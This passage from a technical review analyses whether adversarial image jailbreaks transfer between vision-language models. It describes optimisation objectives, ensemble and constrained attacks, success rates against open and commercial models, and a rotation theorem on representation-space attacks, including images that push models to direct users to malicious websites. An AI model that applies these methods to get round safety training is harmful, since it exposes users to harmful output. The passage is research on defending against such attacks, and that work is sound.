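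Attacks on whole models also depend on the encoder. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) optimizes images on one complete VLM to make others describe things that are not there, and reports better transfer to victims with the same encoder architecture. Mittal and colleagues see the same pattern with a full-model attack that aims at a chosen text. It transfers notably better from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP than between models with dissimilar encoders. Because transfer varied so much, they did not compare targeted success across different architectures and used untargeted attacks for those tests. They also added a term to the objective that acts on the encoder's internal features, and expected it to improve transfer, if at all, only to victims with the same or a similar encoder.

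Zini and colleagues, who published their encoder-only attack in August 2026, leave transfer between architectures as a question for future research.

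## Transfer experiments with attacks through the full model

Dong et al. and Zhang et al. changed the encoder and the type of attack at the same time, so we cannot tell from their results where a full-model attack loses its effect. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer et al., instead keeps the attack fixed and varies the models, using more than 40 open VLMs. Every image jailbroke the models it was optimized on, but almost none worked on other models.

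The study tests jailbreaks rather than misperception and does not include an encoder-only attack for comparison. It therefore measures how poorly one kind of full-model attack transfers, but not whether an encoder-only attack would transfer better.

### The attack, the models and the score

The attack applies the full-model objective to many harmful prompts and, in some experiments, to several surrogates at once. For prompts $p_1, \dots, p_N$, wanted responses $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and a set $S$ of surrogates, the optimization looks for one image $x$ that minimizes

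$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{m \in S}\,\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_m\big(r_n \mid p_n, x\big),$$

where $P_m$ is the probability that model $m$ assigns to a response.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the optimization for 50,000 steps, starting from random noise or from a photograph. They let the pixels take any value, so a tight perturbation budget cannot explain the failures to transfer. The prompts came from three datasets, the best known of which is AdvBench, where every target response begins with "Sure" and restates the request. The largest dataset contains 48,000 training examples on 51 harmful topics. They tested the attacks on prompts they had not used in the optimization.

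Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of several dozen open VLMs built with the same training code. The suite combines different encoders, language models and training data, so two of its models can share an encoder but not a language model, or the reverse. BLIP-2 and LLaVA, by contrast, differ in almost every part. Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 models by pairing each of six newer language models with each of three encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2.

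The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how harmful and helpful each response was, from 1 (safe) to 5, and rescaled the ratings to 0 to 100 percent. An attack's score is the average rating rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, so 50 percent could mean that half the responses were fully harmful and the rest safe, or that every response was rated 3. The researchers also tried two classifiers built to detect harmful text, but dropped them because they often disagreed with the researchers' own judgments.

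The second measure was the loss on unseen prompts. It can detect a shift too small to change the model's output, but it misses harmful responses worded differently from the target.

### No transfer between ordinary pairs of models

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The attack images had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing an encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no difference, nor did the choice of starting image or dataset.

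Attacking several models at once did not improve transfer. For each of three ensembles of eight models, the optimization found an image that jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as a single model required. None of these images jailbroke a model outside its ensemble, even after much longer optimization.

The failures between models with the same encoder are the most informative. The paper describes VLM training as adjusting the projector and the language model, which suggests that two Prismatic models with the same CLIP encoder compute the same features from the same image. If so, the attack disturbs the victim's features as much as the surrogate's, which meets the first condition for transfer. It must then fail later, when a different projector and language model turn those features into text. Sharing an encoder improved an encoder-only misperception attack by 10 to 40 points in the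 captioning tests by Zhang and colleagues, but it did not measurably help the full-model jailbreak between Prismatic models.

Text jailbreaks can transfer between Prismatic models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimized text strings on pairs of these models, and success rates on the other models ranged from zero to 100 percent. They argue that an image acts on a VLM more like a change to its internal activations than like ordinary input.

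Schaeffer and colleagues suggest instead that an image gives the optimizer too much freedom. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows about $10^{104}$ possibilities. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels allows about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$, so plenty of images may exploit the quirks of eight particular models and no others. That would explain why eight models took no longer to jailbreak than one.

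However, the size of the space cannot be the whole explanation, so the loss being optimized must also matter. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with a budget of 8/255 still allows roughly $10^{185{,}000}$ perturbations, and encoder-only attacks find transferable ones in spaces of about that size.

### Models that differ in one step of training

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how similar two models have to be for jailbreak images to transfer between them. They started with a model built from CLIP ViT-L/14 and the language model Vicuna, trained for one epoch on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. They then tested jailbreak images optimized against this model on near-copies that began from identical weights, including the same random starting values in the projector.

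| How the variant's training differed | Effect of the transferred image |
|---|---|
| One or two extra datasets | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| 1.25 to 3 epochs instead of one | Effect weakened with further training; about 40% after three epochs, against about 30% without an attack |
| Two stages instead of one | No transfer |

The attacked model itself scored about 87.5 percent, which is an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 if the rescaling was linear. The attack raised the average rating of the variants trained with extra data from 1.6 to between 2.6 and 3.4, a substantial effect but well short of that on the original model. Since all these models appear to have the same encoder weights, the weaker effect must come from changes to the projector and language model. Adding data to the same starting point leaves those parts similar enough that the attack still partly works.

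The checkpoints show that an attack image can lose strength without new training data, since the later versions of the model had trained again on the same examples. After three epochs, the score was only about 10 points above the level without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that random sampling alone can shift success rates on unattacked models by about 10 points, so the image may have had no real effect by then. An image's success can evidently depend on details of the weights that ordinary training keeps changing.

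The two-stage result points more specifically to the projector. Two-stage training follows the LLaVA recipe of first training the projector alone, and one-stage training skips that step. When joint training starts, the two-stage model's projector has therefore already learned to feed images to the language model, while the one-stage model's projector is still random. Schaeffer and colleagues take the complete lack of transfer as strong evidence that the way image features enter the language model is critical.

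That reading is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the projector. Each language model adapts to its projector during joint training, so the two models end up differing in both the projector and the language model. The experiment also covers only one pair of models. Moving one model's projector into the other would be a more direct test.

### Ensembles of close relatives

These experiments produced nine closely related models: the original, three with extra data, four later checkpoints and the two-stage version. Schaeffer and colleagues set one aside as the victim and attacked one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew, and with eight surrogates the scores came close to the maximum, except when the victim was the two-stage model, which resisted even attacks made with all of the other eight models.

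Eight varied models had produced no transfer, so the number of surrogates does not explain the improvement. Transfer improved because the surrogates were close to the victim, and for some victims they came from both earlier and later in training. For instance, the pair used against the 1.25-epoch checkpoint were the one-epoch and 1.5-epoch versions. An image that works at both ends of such a short stretch of training is likely to work in the middle, so this is a much easier test than attacking an unfamiliar model. The three-epoch checkpoint is a slightly harder test because it had trained for longer than any of its surrogates, and transfer to it improved too.

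The paper does not define "highly similar" mathematically, and its results show why such a definition would be useful. The two-stage model shares its encoder, starting weights and instruction data with the others, yet it behaves like an unrelated model. An attacker could not have predicted this from a description of the architecture. Few attackers would have eight close relatives of a private model, although an attacker might well have the open model from which a company fine-tuned its product.

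### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. They optimized images on the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL using an ordinary full-model attack, then tried the images on copies they had fine-tuned on 3,927 examples of safe reasoning about images. They fine-tuned different parts of the model in different copies. The ranges below cover four perturbation budgets, from 16/255 to no limit.

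| Parts changed by fine-tuning | Success, 2B model | Success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the attacked model) | 80–95% | 85–99% |
| Language model | 27–52% | 41–71% |
| Language model and projector | 24–47% | 43–65% |
| Language model and encoder | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0% |

Fine-tuning the projector along with the language model made little difference, while fine-tuning the encoder stopped the attack completely. These results are compatible with the importance that Schaeffer and colleagues attach to the projector if a full-model jailbreak survives small changes after the encoder, but not large changes there or even modest changes to the encoder itself. Wang and colleagues slightly adjusted a projector that was already trained, whereas the two-stage model had obtained its projector in a different way. The near-copies in the Prismatic experiments apparently never differed in their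 encoders, so those experiments could not have shown how much a changed encoder matters.

The fine-tuned models could still be jailbroken despite the zeros. Wang and colleagues modified the attack to randomly vary the encoder's weights during optimization and add an instruction to the prompt. This version succeeded on 87 to 97 percent of requests against the same models, but its images transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the model.

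### Earlier reports of success

Niu and colleagues had already reported jailbreak images that transfer. They optimized images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported success on four other open VLMs: MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues discuss why their results are so different. They are not sure of the reason, but they raise several doubts about the earlier study.

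Schaeffer and colleagues' most serious objection is that Niu and colleagues did not report how often the victim models complied without an attack. The attack's success rate on LLaVA was about 25 percent, roughly the rate Schaeffer and colleagues saw on unattacked models. They also gave LLaVA the prompt from the main published example of transfer, a request for a fake news article about a politician, without an image, and it wrote nearly the same article.

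The scoring was also more lenient. Niu and colleagues counted a response as a success if it did not open with a listed refusal phrase, so nonsense could count. They also accepted responses that partly described a harmful picture, and some of their images started as pictures of things like grenades.

Whether an attack appears to transfer can depend heavily on how success is scored. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model of Qwen2-VL-7B on general-purpose data, which weakened its safety training so much that it failed to refuse 45 percent of harmful requests even without an attack. With a transferred image at a budget of 16/255, it failed to refuse 91 percent, but it produced the attack's target phrase on only 3.5 percent of requests.

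Still, the appendix does not refute the earlier claim. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the 25 percent with a baseline from their own, stricter scoring, and one example that works without an image does not rule out an effect on other prompts. Three of the four victims might also have been closer to MiniGPT-4 than most Prismatic models are to each other. At least one, InstructBLIP, uses the same EVA-CLIP encoder. But the claim remains unproven because the published results lack the comparison that would settle it.

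The same appendix lists earlier attacks on VLMs and whether they transferred. Besides the attack by Niu and colleagues, it lists those by Zhao and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Tu and colleagues as transferring without qualification. These last three studies all include misperception attacks. The appendix lists the attack by Qi and colleagues, whose images made other models' responses more toxic, as partially transferring. This suggests that an attack's goal may matter as much as the surrogate, though the studies also differ in their models, budgets and measures.

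### Forcing a fixed sentence

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested images meant to make a model answer every prompt with the same sentence, which directs the user to a malicious website. The attack never transferred between LLaVA and BLIP-2 in either direction.

Bailey and colleagues then optimized one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded on 99.8 percent of prompts with LLaVA, 80.6 percent with InstructBLIP and none with BLIP-2. They had chosen among their optimization settings using the loss on BLIP-2, which should have favored transfer. InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 also have similar encoders, so this is another case in which a similar encoder was not enough for the attack to transfer.

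Their success rate misses a small effect because it counts only exact copies of the sentence. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of a correct token rose from under 1 percent to between 2 and 5 percent. The image made the sentence more likely, but still far too unlikely for BLIP-2 to produce all of it. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might do better, but the later failures with eight models make that less likely for an ensemble of unrelated VLMs.

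Bailey and colleagues also explain why the encoder-only attacks of Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues do not extend to making an image carry an instruction. In informal tests, they could not bring an image's features close enough to those of a text prompt to affect the model. Misperception does not face this obstacle, but neither Bailey and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues compared encoder-only and full-model surrogates on that task.

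### A model without a separate projector

The VLMs considered so far attach an encoder to an existing language model. Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, instead converts an image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them together with the text. Meta trained it on both from the start. Researchers call this design early fusion. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested whether jailbreak images transfer any better from such a model.

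Choosing a token from a fixed list is a discrete step, so gradients cannot pass through it. Rando and colleagues replaced the step with a small neural network that approximates it smoothly. One of their two versions predicts the selected token, and the other directly outputs the language model's embedding of that token.

Their best image, made with the second version, jailbroke Chameleon-7B on 72.5 percent of 80 unseen prompts. None of their images worked on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, a conventional VLM, the success rate was 10.0 percent, compared with 8.8 percent without an attack, a difference of one prompt out of 80.

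This evidence is weaker than it appears because images made with the second version of the network depend on the approximation. In a test with a separate image for each prompt, they succeeded 70.0 percent of the time with the approximation in place and 0 percent of the time when the model used its normal tokens. Images that fail on the original model in normal use are unlikely to transfer. The first version is a fairer test, since its images still succeeded 47.5 percent of the time under normal conditions, and they did not transfer either.

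Chameleon-30B is also unusually hard to attack. It refused 98.8 percent of the requests without any attack, and Rando and colleagues note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. Adversarial text strings made on Chameleon-7B succeeded on at most 6.3 percent of prompts with Chameleon-30B. The best of these strings reached 41.3 percent on LLaVA-1.6, so that model was clearly open to attacks transferred from Chameleon, though not to these images.

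### Newer open models

In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues repeated the ensemble experiment with four newer or widely used VLMs. They optimized an image on three of the models and tested it on the fourth, using a safety classifier to identify harmful responses.

| Model left out | Question alone | Image made on the other three |
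|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 31.4% |

The paper presents this as evidence of transfer across models, but only LLaVA-1.5 shows a sizeable increase. On the models used in the optimization, the same images succeeded 32 to 96 percent of the time. Optimizing the images to elicit various agreeable answers instead of one fixed phrase produced almost the same results on the models left out of the optimization.

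LLaVA-1.5 is also easy to jailbreak. Starting its response with "Sure, here it is" raised the rate of harmful responses to 45.3 percent without any image. The baseline consists of questions without an image, so some of the increase seen with adversarial images may come from adding any image. Comparing against a harmless image would have separated the two effects.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, reran two older full-model attacks on newer VLMs. (They are not the Cui and colleagues whose encoder-only attack Zhang and colleagues tested.) One of the older attacks, UMK, optimizes an image together with a string of text. With Qwen2-VL-7B as the surrogate, it gave these success rates on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests:

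| Model | No attack | UMK |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 18.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 20.6% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.4% | 12.7% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.0% | 50.8% |

The attack often made the five other models less likely to give a harmful answer. Their average rate of harmful answers fell from 40.6 percent without an attack to 20.0 percent with one. Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop on their fully fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, where transferred images reduced the share of toxic text completions from 5.4 percent to as little as 1.3 percent. Neither study establishes why, but a heavily distorted image may confuse a model or make it more cautious.

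UMK raised the success rate on one of three commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, from 26.0 to 37.8 percent, and lowered it on the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. VAJM, the other older attack, succeeded on only 1 percent of SafeBench requests against the surrogate itself, so its poor results on other models are not evidence about transfer.

Cui and colleagues also measured how much of an attack's effect carries over to other models. They optimized an image with a loss that rewards the general meaning of the target response instead of its exact words, without constraining the image. Compared with the same prompts and no image, it raised the success rate by 74 points on Qwen2-VL-7B (from 15.9 to 89.8 percent), but by an average of 11 points on four other models (from 40.8 to 52.0 percent). Constraining the image, by moving and rotating it during optimization and penalizing fine-grained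 noise, raised the average on those four models to 71.8 percent. This gain fits the view in *FORCE* (2025) that ordinary jailbreak images rely on features peculiar to the surrogate and lose their effect when the pixels change slightly.

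## A mathematical account of why some attacks transfer

Image jailbreaks mostly fail to transfer between VLMs, yet adversarial images transfer between image classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models. To explain all three observations, Gupta and colleagues propose that transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. All models receive their input in the same form, so a change to the input can affect them in the same way. But each model has its own internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, so a change made directly to one model's activations generally won't have the same effect in another.

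The paper calls the two kinds data-space and representation-space attacks. The second is easy to confuse with encoder-only attacks, which change only pixels. A representation-space attack adds numbers directly to the model's activations, which an outsider cannot do to a commercial model. It is relevant here because it may help explain when image attacks transfer.

### Two networks that compute the same function

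The theory begins with a network that produces a single number,

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the network's representation of the input $x$, a list of $H$ activations, and the readout $w$ is the list of weights that turns these activations into an output. The representation can be any function of the input.

Now take any invertible $H \times H$ matrix $Q$ and build a second network with

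$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w.$$

The two changes cancel:

$$\tilde f(x) = \tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = f(x).$$

The networks give the same output for every input, although their activations differ. If $Q$ is a rotation, the activations contain the same information in different coordinates.

Suppose an attacker changes the input $x$ by $\delta$. Since $\tilde f$ and $f$ agree on every input, they agree on $x+\delta$, so the attack has the same effect on both. This holds for any $Q$ and any method of finding $\delta$.

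Suppose instead that the attacker adds $\eta$ to the activations. The first network's output becomes $f(x) + w \cdot \eta$, while the second's becomes

$$(Q^{\top} w) \cdot \big(Q^{-1}\phi(x) + \eta\big) = f(x) + w \cdot (Q\eta).$$

The damage is equal only if $w \cdot (Q\eta) = w \cdot \eta$. The paper restates this condition as $w^{\top}Q = w^{\top}$, which is stricter because it requires the equality to hold for every activation perturbation $\eta$. A single perturbation transfers if the equality holds for that perturbation alone. Even the stricter condition leaves $Q$ a lot of freedom, because $Q$ must preserve the readout $w \cdot \eta$ but can scramble the other directions.

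An attacker who knew $Q$ could add $Q^{-1}\eta$ to the second network and recover the full effect, $w \cdot \eta$. Bello, Das and colleagues did something similar with real language models in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025). They learned a linear map with a constant shift between the hidden states of a small model and a large one. They used it to transfer steering vectors, which are activation changes that push a model towards some behavior, and found strong evidence that the vectors can keep their effect. Learning such a map requires access to both models' activations, so this method would not help against a victim whose activations are hidden.

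### How much survives a random rotation

To put a number on the loss, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection, with all of them equally likely. An attacker who may add a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ does best by pushing straight along the readout, with $\eta = \varepsilon w / \|w\|$. That changes the attacked network's output by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. The share of this effect that appears in the second network is

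$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A ratio of 1 means full transfer, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means that the attack pushes the second network the wrong way.

A random rotation sends the direction of $w$ to a random point on the unit sphere in $H$ dimensions, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. By symmetry its average is zero, and the attack helps or hurts with equal probability. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so the variance of each coordinate is $1/H$. The paper also derives the typical size and a bound on large values:

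$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr\big(|R| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\Big).$$

The 7-to-8-billion-parameter language models in the paper have $H = 4096$. For that size the standard deviation is $1/64$, or about 0.016, and the mean absolute ratio is about 0.012. The chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is at most

$$2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{4095 \times 0.01}{2}\Big) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-9},$$

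which is below one in a hundred million. One of the paper's headings describes the harm itself as falling exponentially with $H$, but the typical harm falls only as $1/\sqrt{H}$. What falls exponentially is the chance of exceeding a fixed share.

Using more surrogates would not help in this setting. The same distribution describes the effect of any activation perturbation chosen without knowledge of the victim's $Q$, measured as a fraction of the largest effect a perturbation of that length could have. A perturbation optimized on eight independently rotated networks is therefore no better against a ninth than one optimized on a single network.

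Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. Two models trained on similar data may also be better aligned than chance. The theorem proves that activation attacks are not guaranteed to transfer between models that behave identically, but experiments are needed to show how closely real models resemble this case.

### Image classifiers and soft prompts

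Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Each reached about 95 percent accuracy. They then attacked one, three, five or seven networks at a time, searching for a single perturbation that would make the networks classify 20 images of one class as another class they had chosen.

Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations at layers 5, 7 and 9 worked on the attacked networks but largely failed on the others. Those at layer 1 occasionally transferred in part, perhaps because the networks' representations have diverged less by that point. Attacking more networks made no apparent difference, in line with the rotation argument.

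The pixel results in this experiment are less surprising given how large the changes were allowed to be. The limit on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit is about eight times the common budget of 8/255, which is large enough to draw visible parts of the target class onto the picture. Other classifiers could respond to those parts for the same reason a person would. Pixels and activations also have different scales, so the same numerical limit is not comparable between them.

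For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors that an optimizer can adjust freely and that the model receives where it would normally receive the vectors of ordinary words. They optimized 80 such vectors to make a model comply with the harmful requests in AdvBench, then gave the same vectors to other models with the same $H$. They tested eight models in three groups, with $H$ equal to 2,048, 4,096 or 5,120, and repeated each attack five times.

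The results on the attacked models varied widely between repetitions. The vectors almost always failed on other models, even when they had worked well on their source model. The experiment did not include a matching text attack on the same eight models. Gupta and colleagues instead cite an earlier study of text attacks that used different models.

Research on harmless tasks better tests whether coordinates are the obstacle. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, trained soft prompts to extract facts such as a person's place of birth from the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They first copied the vectors directly from one model to the other. Then they described each vector by its cosine similarity to 8,192 words in both models' vocabularies, and searched the second model for a vector with the same similarities. Rotating a model's whole embedding space leaves these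 similarities unchanged, so the method can cancel a rotation even when the rotation is unknown.

| Soft prompt moved from → to | Copied directly | Matched through shared words | Trained on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base → RoBERTa-base | 0.1% | 17.7% | 46.2% |
| RoBERTa-base → BERT-base | 0.1% | 31.3% | 50.6% |
| BERT-large → RoBERTa-large | 6.3% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-large → BERT-large | 0.5% | 12.5% | 52.0% |

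The figures are the share of facts the second model completed correctly. Copying the prompt directly nearly always failed, while changing the coordinates recovered between a quarter and three-fifths of the accuracy of a prompt trained on the second model. Mismatched coordinates therefore explain a large part of the failure. The remaining gap suggests that the models also differ in ways no rotation can correct, although the matching procedure may lose information too.

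### Models with aligned representations

If misalignment prevents transfer, attacks should transfer between models with nearly the same activations. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets, saving a copy every 200 steps up to 800. Including the original, they had 13 closely related models. Soft prompts optimized on one of them transferred consistently to the others, often with the same success rate as on the source.

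The researchers compared the models' activations on 100 passages of web text. For every pair in the Llama family the average cosine similarity was above 0.9. For pairs of independently developed models it was below 0.05, close to the value for unrelated directions. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), an earlier study of soft prompts, had found the same exception. It reports extremely poor transfer except between a model and a smaller one distilled from it, probably because the smaller model had started with the larger one's word vectors.

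Gupta and colleagues also measured centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another. It exceeded 0.99 within the Llama family but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. CKA cannot detect the misalignment the theorem describes. If each row of $A$ holds one model's activations for one input, CKA depends on $A$ only through $AA^{\top}$. Rotating the activations by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ gives $AQQ^{\top}A^{\top}$, which is the same matrix. Two models related by a random rotation would therefore have a CKA of exactly 1, yet activation attacks would almost never transfer between them.

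Cosine similarity does detect rotations, but it is also only a rough guide, because it averages over the activations that ordinary inputs produce, whereas the theorem depends on the readout direction. Gupta and colleagues call both measures heuristic.

A newer result fits the theory less well. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts of one to three vectors on Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM with $H = 4096$, to help it find objects in unfamiliar kinds of images, then loaded the same vectors into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. The newer model's average detection score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, while the original model scored 14.7 with the same prompts. The rise is about 17 percent of the gap between 9.9 and 14.7, whereas a random rotation would typically leave about 1 percent.

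The average combines large gains and large losses. The vectors improved the score on 13 of 20 datasets, by 2.9 points on average, and reduced it on the other seven, by an average of 3.1. This split is compatible with the theorem's coin toss, since 20 tosses would produce 13 or more gains about 13 percent of the time. The effects are larger than the theorem predicts, because a randomly rotated vector should do almost nothing. However, a real model is not linear, and an unfamiliar vector may disrupt it whatever its direction. The study's results also come from single training runs.

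In the same study, a written description of each soft prompt transferred worse than the prompt's vectors on 18 of the 20 datasets. This contradicts a simple rule that inputs transfer and activations do not, since text is an input that any model can process. Part of the difference arose because the description was already less effective than the soft prompt on the original model.

### Text attacks on vision-language models

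Gupta and colleagues tested input attacks on VLMs using text. They used 16 models from the Prismatic suite, the same suite in which Schaeffer and colleagues had found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between ordinary pairs of models. Gupta and colleagues used 25 AdvBench requests to optimize a text string on two models at a time. The string could be added to any harmful request, and they then tested it on the other 14 models.

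They repeated this for eight pairs, and every attack transferred to some of the other models. Transfer appeared stronger when the surrogate and victim had language models from the same family, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference. The vision encoder result is unsurprising because the researchers gave the models no images, so in effect they tested the language models inside the VLMs.

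The contrast with image jailbreaks is real, but it could have several causes, because text and image attacks also differ in search space and optimizer.

Text attacks are not guaranteed to transfer either. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models. They measured the similarity of two models by how often both placed the same prompts close together, using 10,000 harmless prompts. Rotating a model's representations does not change this measure. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no highly similar pair had poor transfer.

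They also raised the similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks made on the imitator then worked better on the original model. This agrees with the first half of the theorem, in which input attacks transfer because the two networks compute the same function. Input attacks can also fail to transfer when the functions differ.

Transfer also depends on the type of text. A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that jailbreaks asking the model to play a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Both are ordinary text input, so the place where the attacker makes the change cannot explain the difference. According to the paper, the difference arises because natural language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers depend on peculiarities of each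 model.

### The projector measurements

Gupta and colleagues regard text as a VLM's real input and an image as a change to its activations, somewhat like a brain implant. They looked for evidence for this view by comparing how VLMs represent 100 CIFAR-10 images at different stages of processing.

After the projector, no two VLMs had similar image representations, as measured by cosine similarity. At the final layer of the language model, VLMs built on the same language model again had very similar representations. The paper takes this as evidence that each projector represents images differently and that the language models later realign these representations.

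The researchers also extracted the encoders' raw features, which come before the projector, but did not report how similar they were. Without that comparison, the low similarities after the projector could partly reflect differences between the encoders. This is not a concern for two VLMs with the same frozen encoder.

The CKA values after the projector were high for some groups of models. Two models that held the same information in rotated coordinates would have high CKA but low cosine similarity. The CKA formula printed in the paper omits the centering step, so a large component common to all images could also raise the value. If the models do differ by a rotation, however, the paper's conclusion about images does not follow from the theorem.

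### Whether images count as activations

A pixel perturbation is a change to the input. Taken literally, the theorem therefore puts image jailbreaks among the attacks that transfer, and a mismatch of coordinates after the projector cannot change that. Let $z$ be the features from a shared encoder, and suppose the surrogate's output is $w \cdot Wz$, where $W$ is its projector. Give the victim the projector $Q^{-1}W$ and the readout $Q^{\top}w$. Then

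$$(Q^{\top}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}Wz) = w \cdot Wz$$

for every image, adversarial or not. The projected images could be at right angles in the two models, and every image jailbreak would still transfer perfectly.

Image jailbreaks can fail to transfer only if the victim's language model does not fully compensate for the difference between the projectors. On ordinary images, training pushes it to compensate, because both models learn to describe those images correctly. Nothing forces the same agreement for feature changes that ordinary images rarely produce, and an image optimized for thousands of steps with no limit on its pixels could easily depend on such changes. This plausibly explains the failures, but it requires the two models to compute different functions away from their training data, whereas the rotation argument assumes that they compute the same one.

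The comparison with text has a similar weakness. The abstract of a revised version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, contrasts text, which enters through a shared tokenizer, with images, which pass through projectors specific to each model. But each language model also converts tokens into its own vectors, and the soft-prompt experiments show that these vectors are poorly aligned between independent models. Text attacks can still transfer, so a conversion that differs between models is not enough to stop an attack from transferring, although continuous inputs may give the optimizer more ways to exploit the difference.

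Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their account. They optimized a perturbation to an image's representation after the projector, using only the language model that follows. These perturbations transferred to other VLMs. This is a representation-space attack at the point where they found no two models to be similar, so the theory as stated predicts that it should not transfer. It also closely resembles a soft prompt, since both give the language model freely chosen vectors, and soft prompts had not transferred between independent language models.

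Gupta and colleagues conclude that the language models are aligned well enough for attacks to transfer, but that the projectors prevent it. This is consistent with the algebra, because adding $\eta$ to a victim with readout $w_V$ changes its output by $w_V \cdot \eta$, which does not depend on how the victim represents the image. Two models with similar readouts can therefore react similarly to the same added vector even if they represent the image differently. Victims built on the same language model as the surrogate would probably have readouts similar to the surrogate's, much like the fine-tuned copies of Llama.

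In the theorem, though, a single matrix $Q$ transforms both the representation and the readout, so a difference in one generally brings a difference in the other. If the projected images differ while the language models respond similarly, then the relation that the theorem assumes does not hold between these VLMs. The experiment supports the claim that the projector blocks transfer, but it also shows that attacks can transfer from a layer where the models' representations are dissimilar.

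The account must also explain why some adversarial images do transfer between VLMs. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues suggest that the earlier successful attacks had easier goals. Some used meaningful pictures or text within the image, some produced generally toxic output instead of compliance with specific requests, and some made a separate image for each case. They leave open which of these differences matters. They suggest that their own goal, one image that overrides refusals for any request, may make images more brittle and so "more representation-space like". If so, an image can behave more or less like an activation perturbation depending on the attacker's goal. The distinction then no longer follows from where the attacker makes the change, and it becomes harder to test.

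The versions also differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. The 2025 paper calls geometric alignment one sufficient condition for transfer and allows that there may be others, which is about as much as its experiments support. The revised abstract, from a spotlight paper at ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* workshop in April 2026, describes alignment as the key mechanism. Cui and colleagues instead attribute poor transfer to a spiky loss landscape, in which the usual objective leads the optimizer to solutions that fit only the surrogate. Their constrained images transferred much better without any change to the models' alignment, which is difficult to explain if misaligned projectors are the only obstacle.

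### What the theorem implies for encoder-only attacks

The rotation argument does not predict that encoder-only attacks will do better than full-model attacks. Both change pixels, so both transfer exactly between networks that compute the same function. An encoder-only attack that maximizes the distance between the altered and original features has the same value in rotated coordinates, since

$$\|Q^{-1}f(x+\delta) - Q^{-1}f(x)\| = \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

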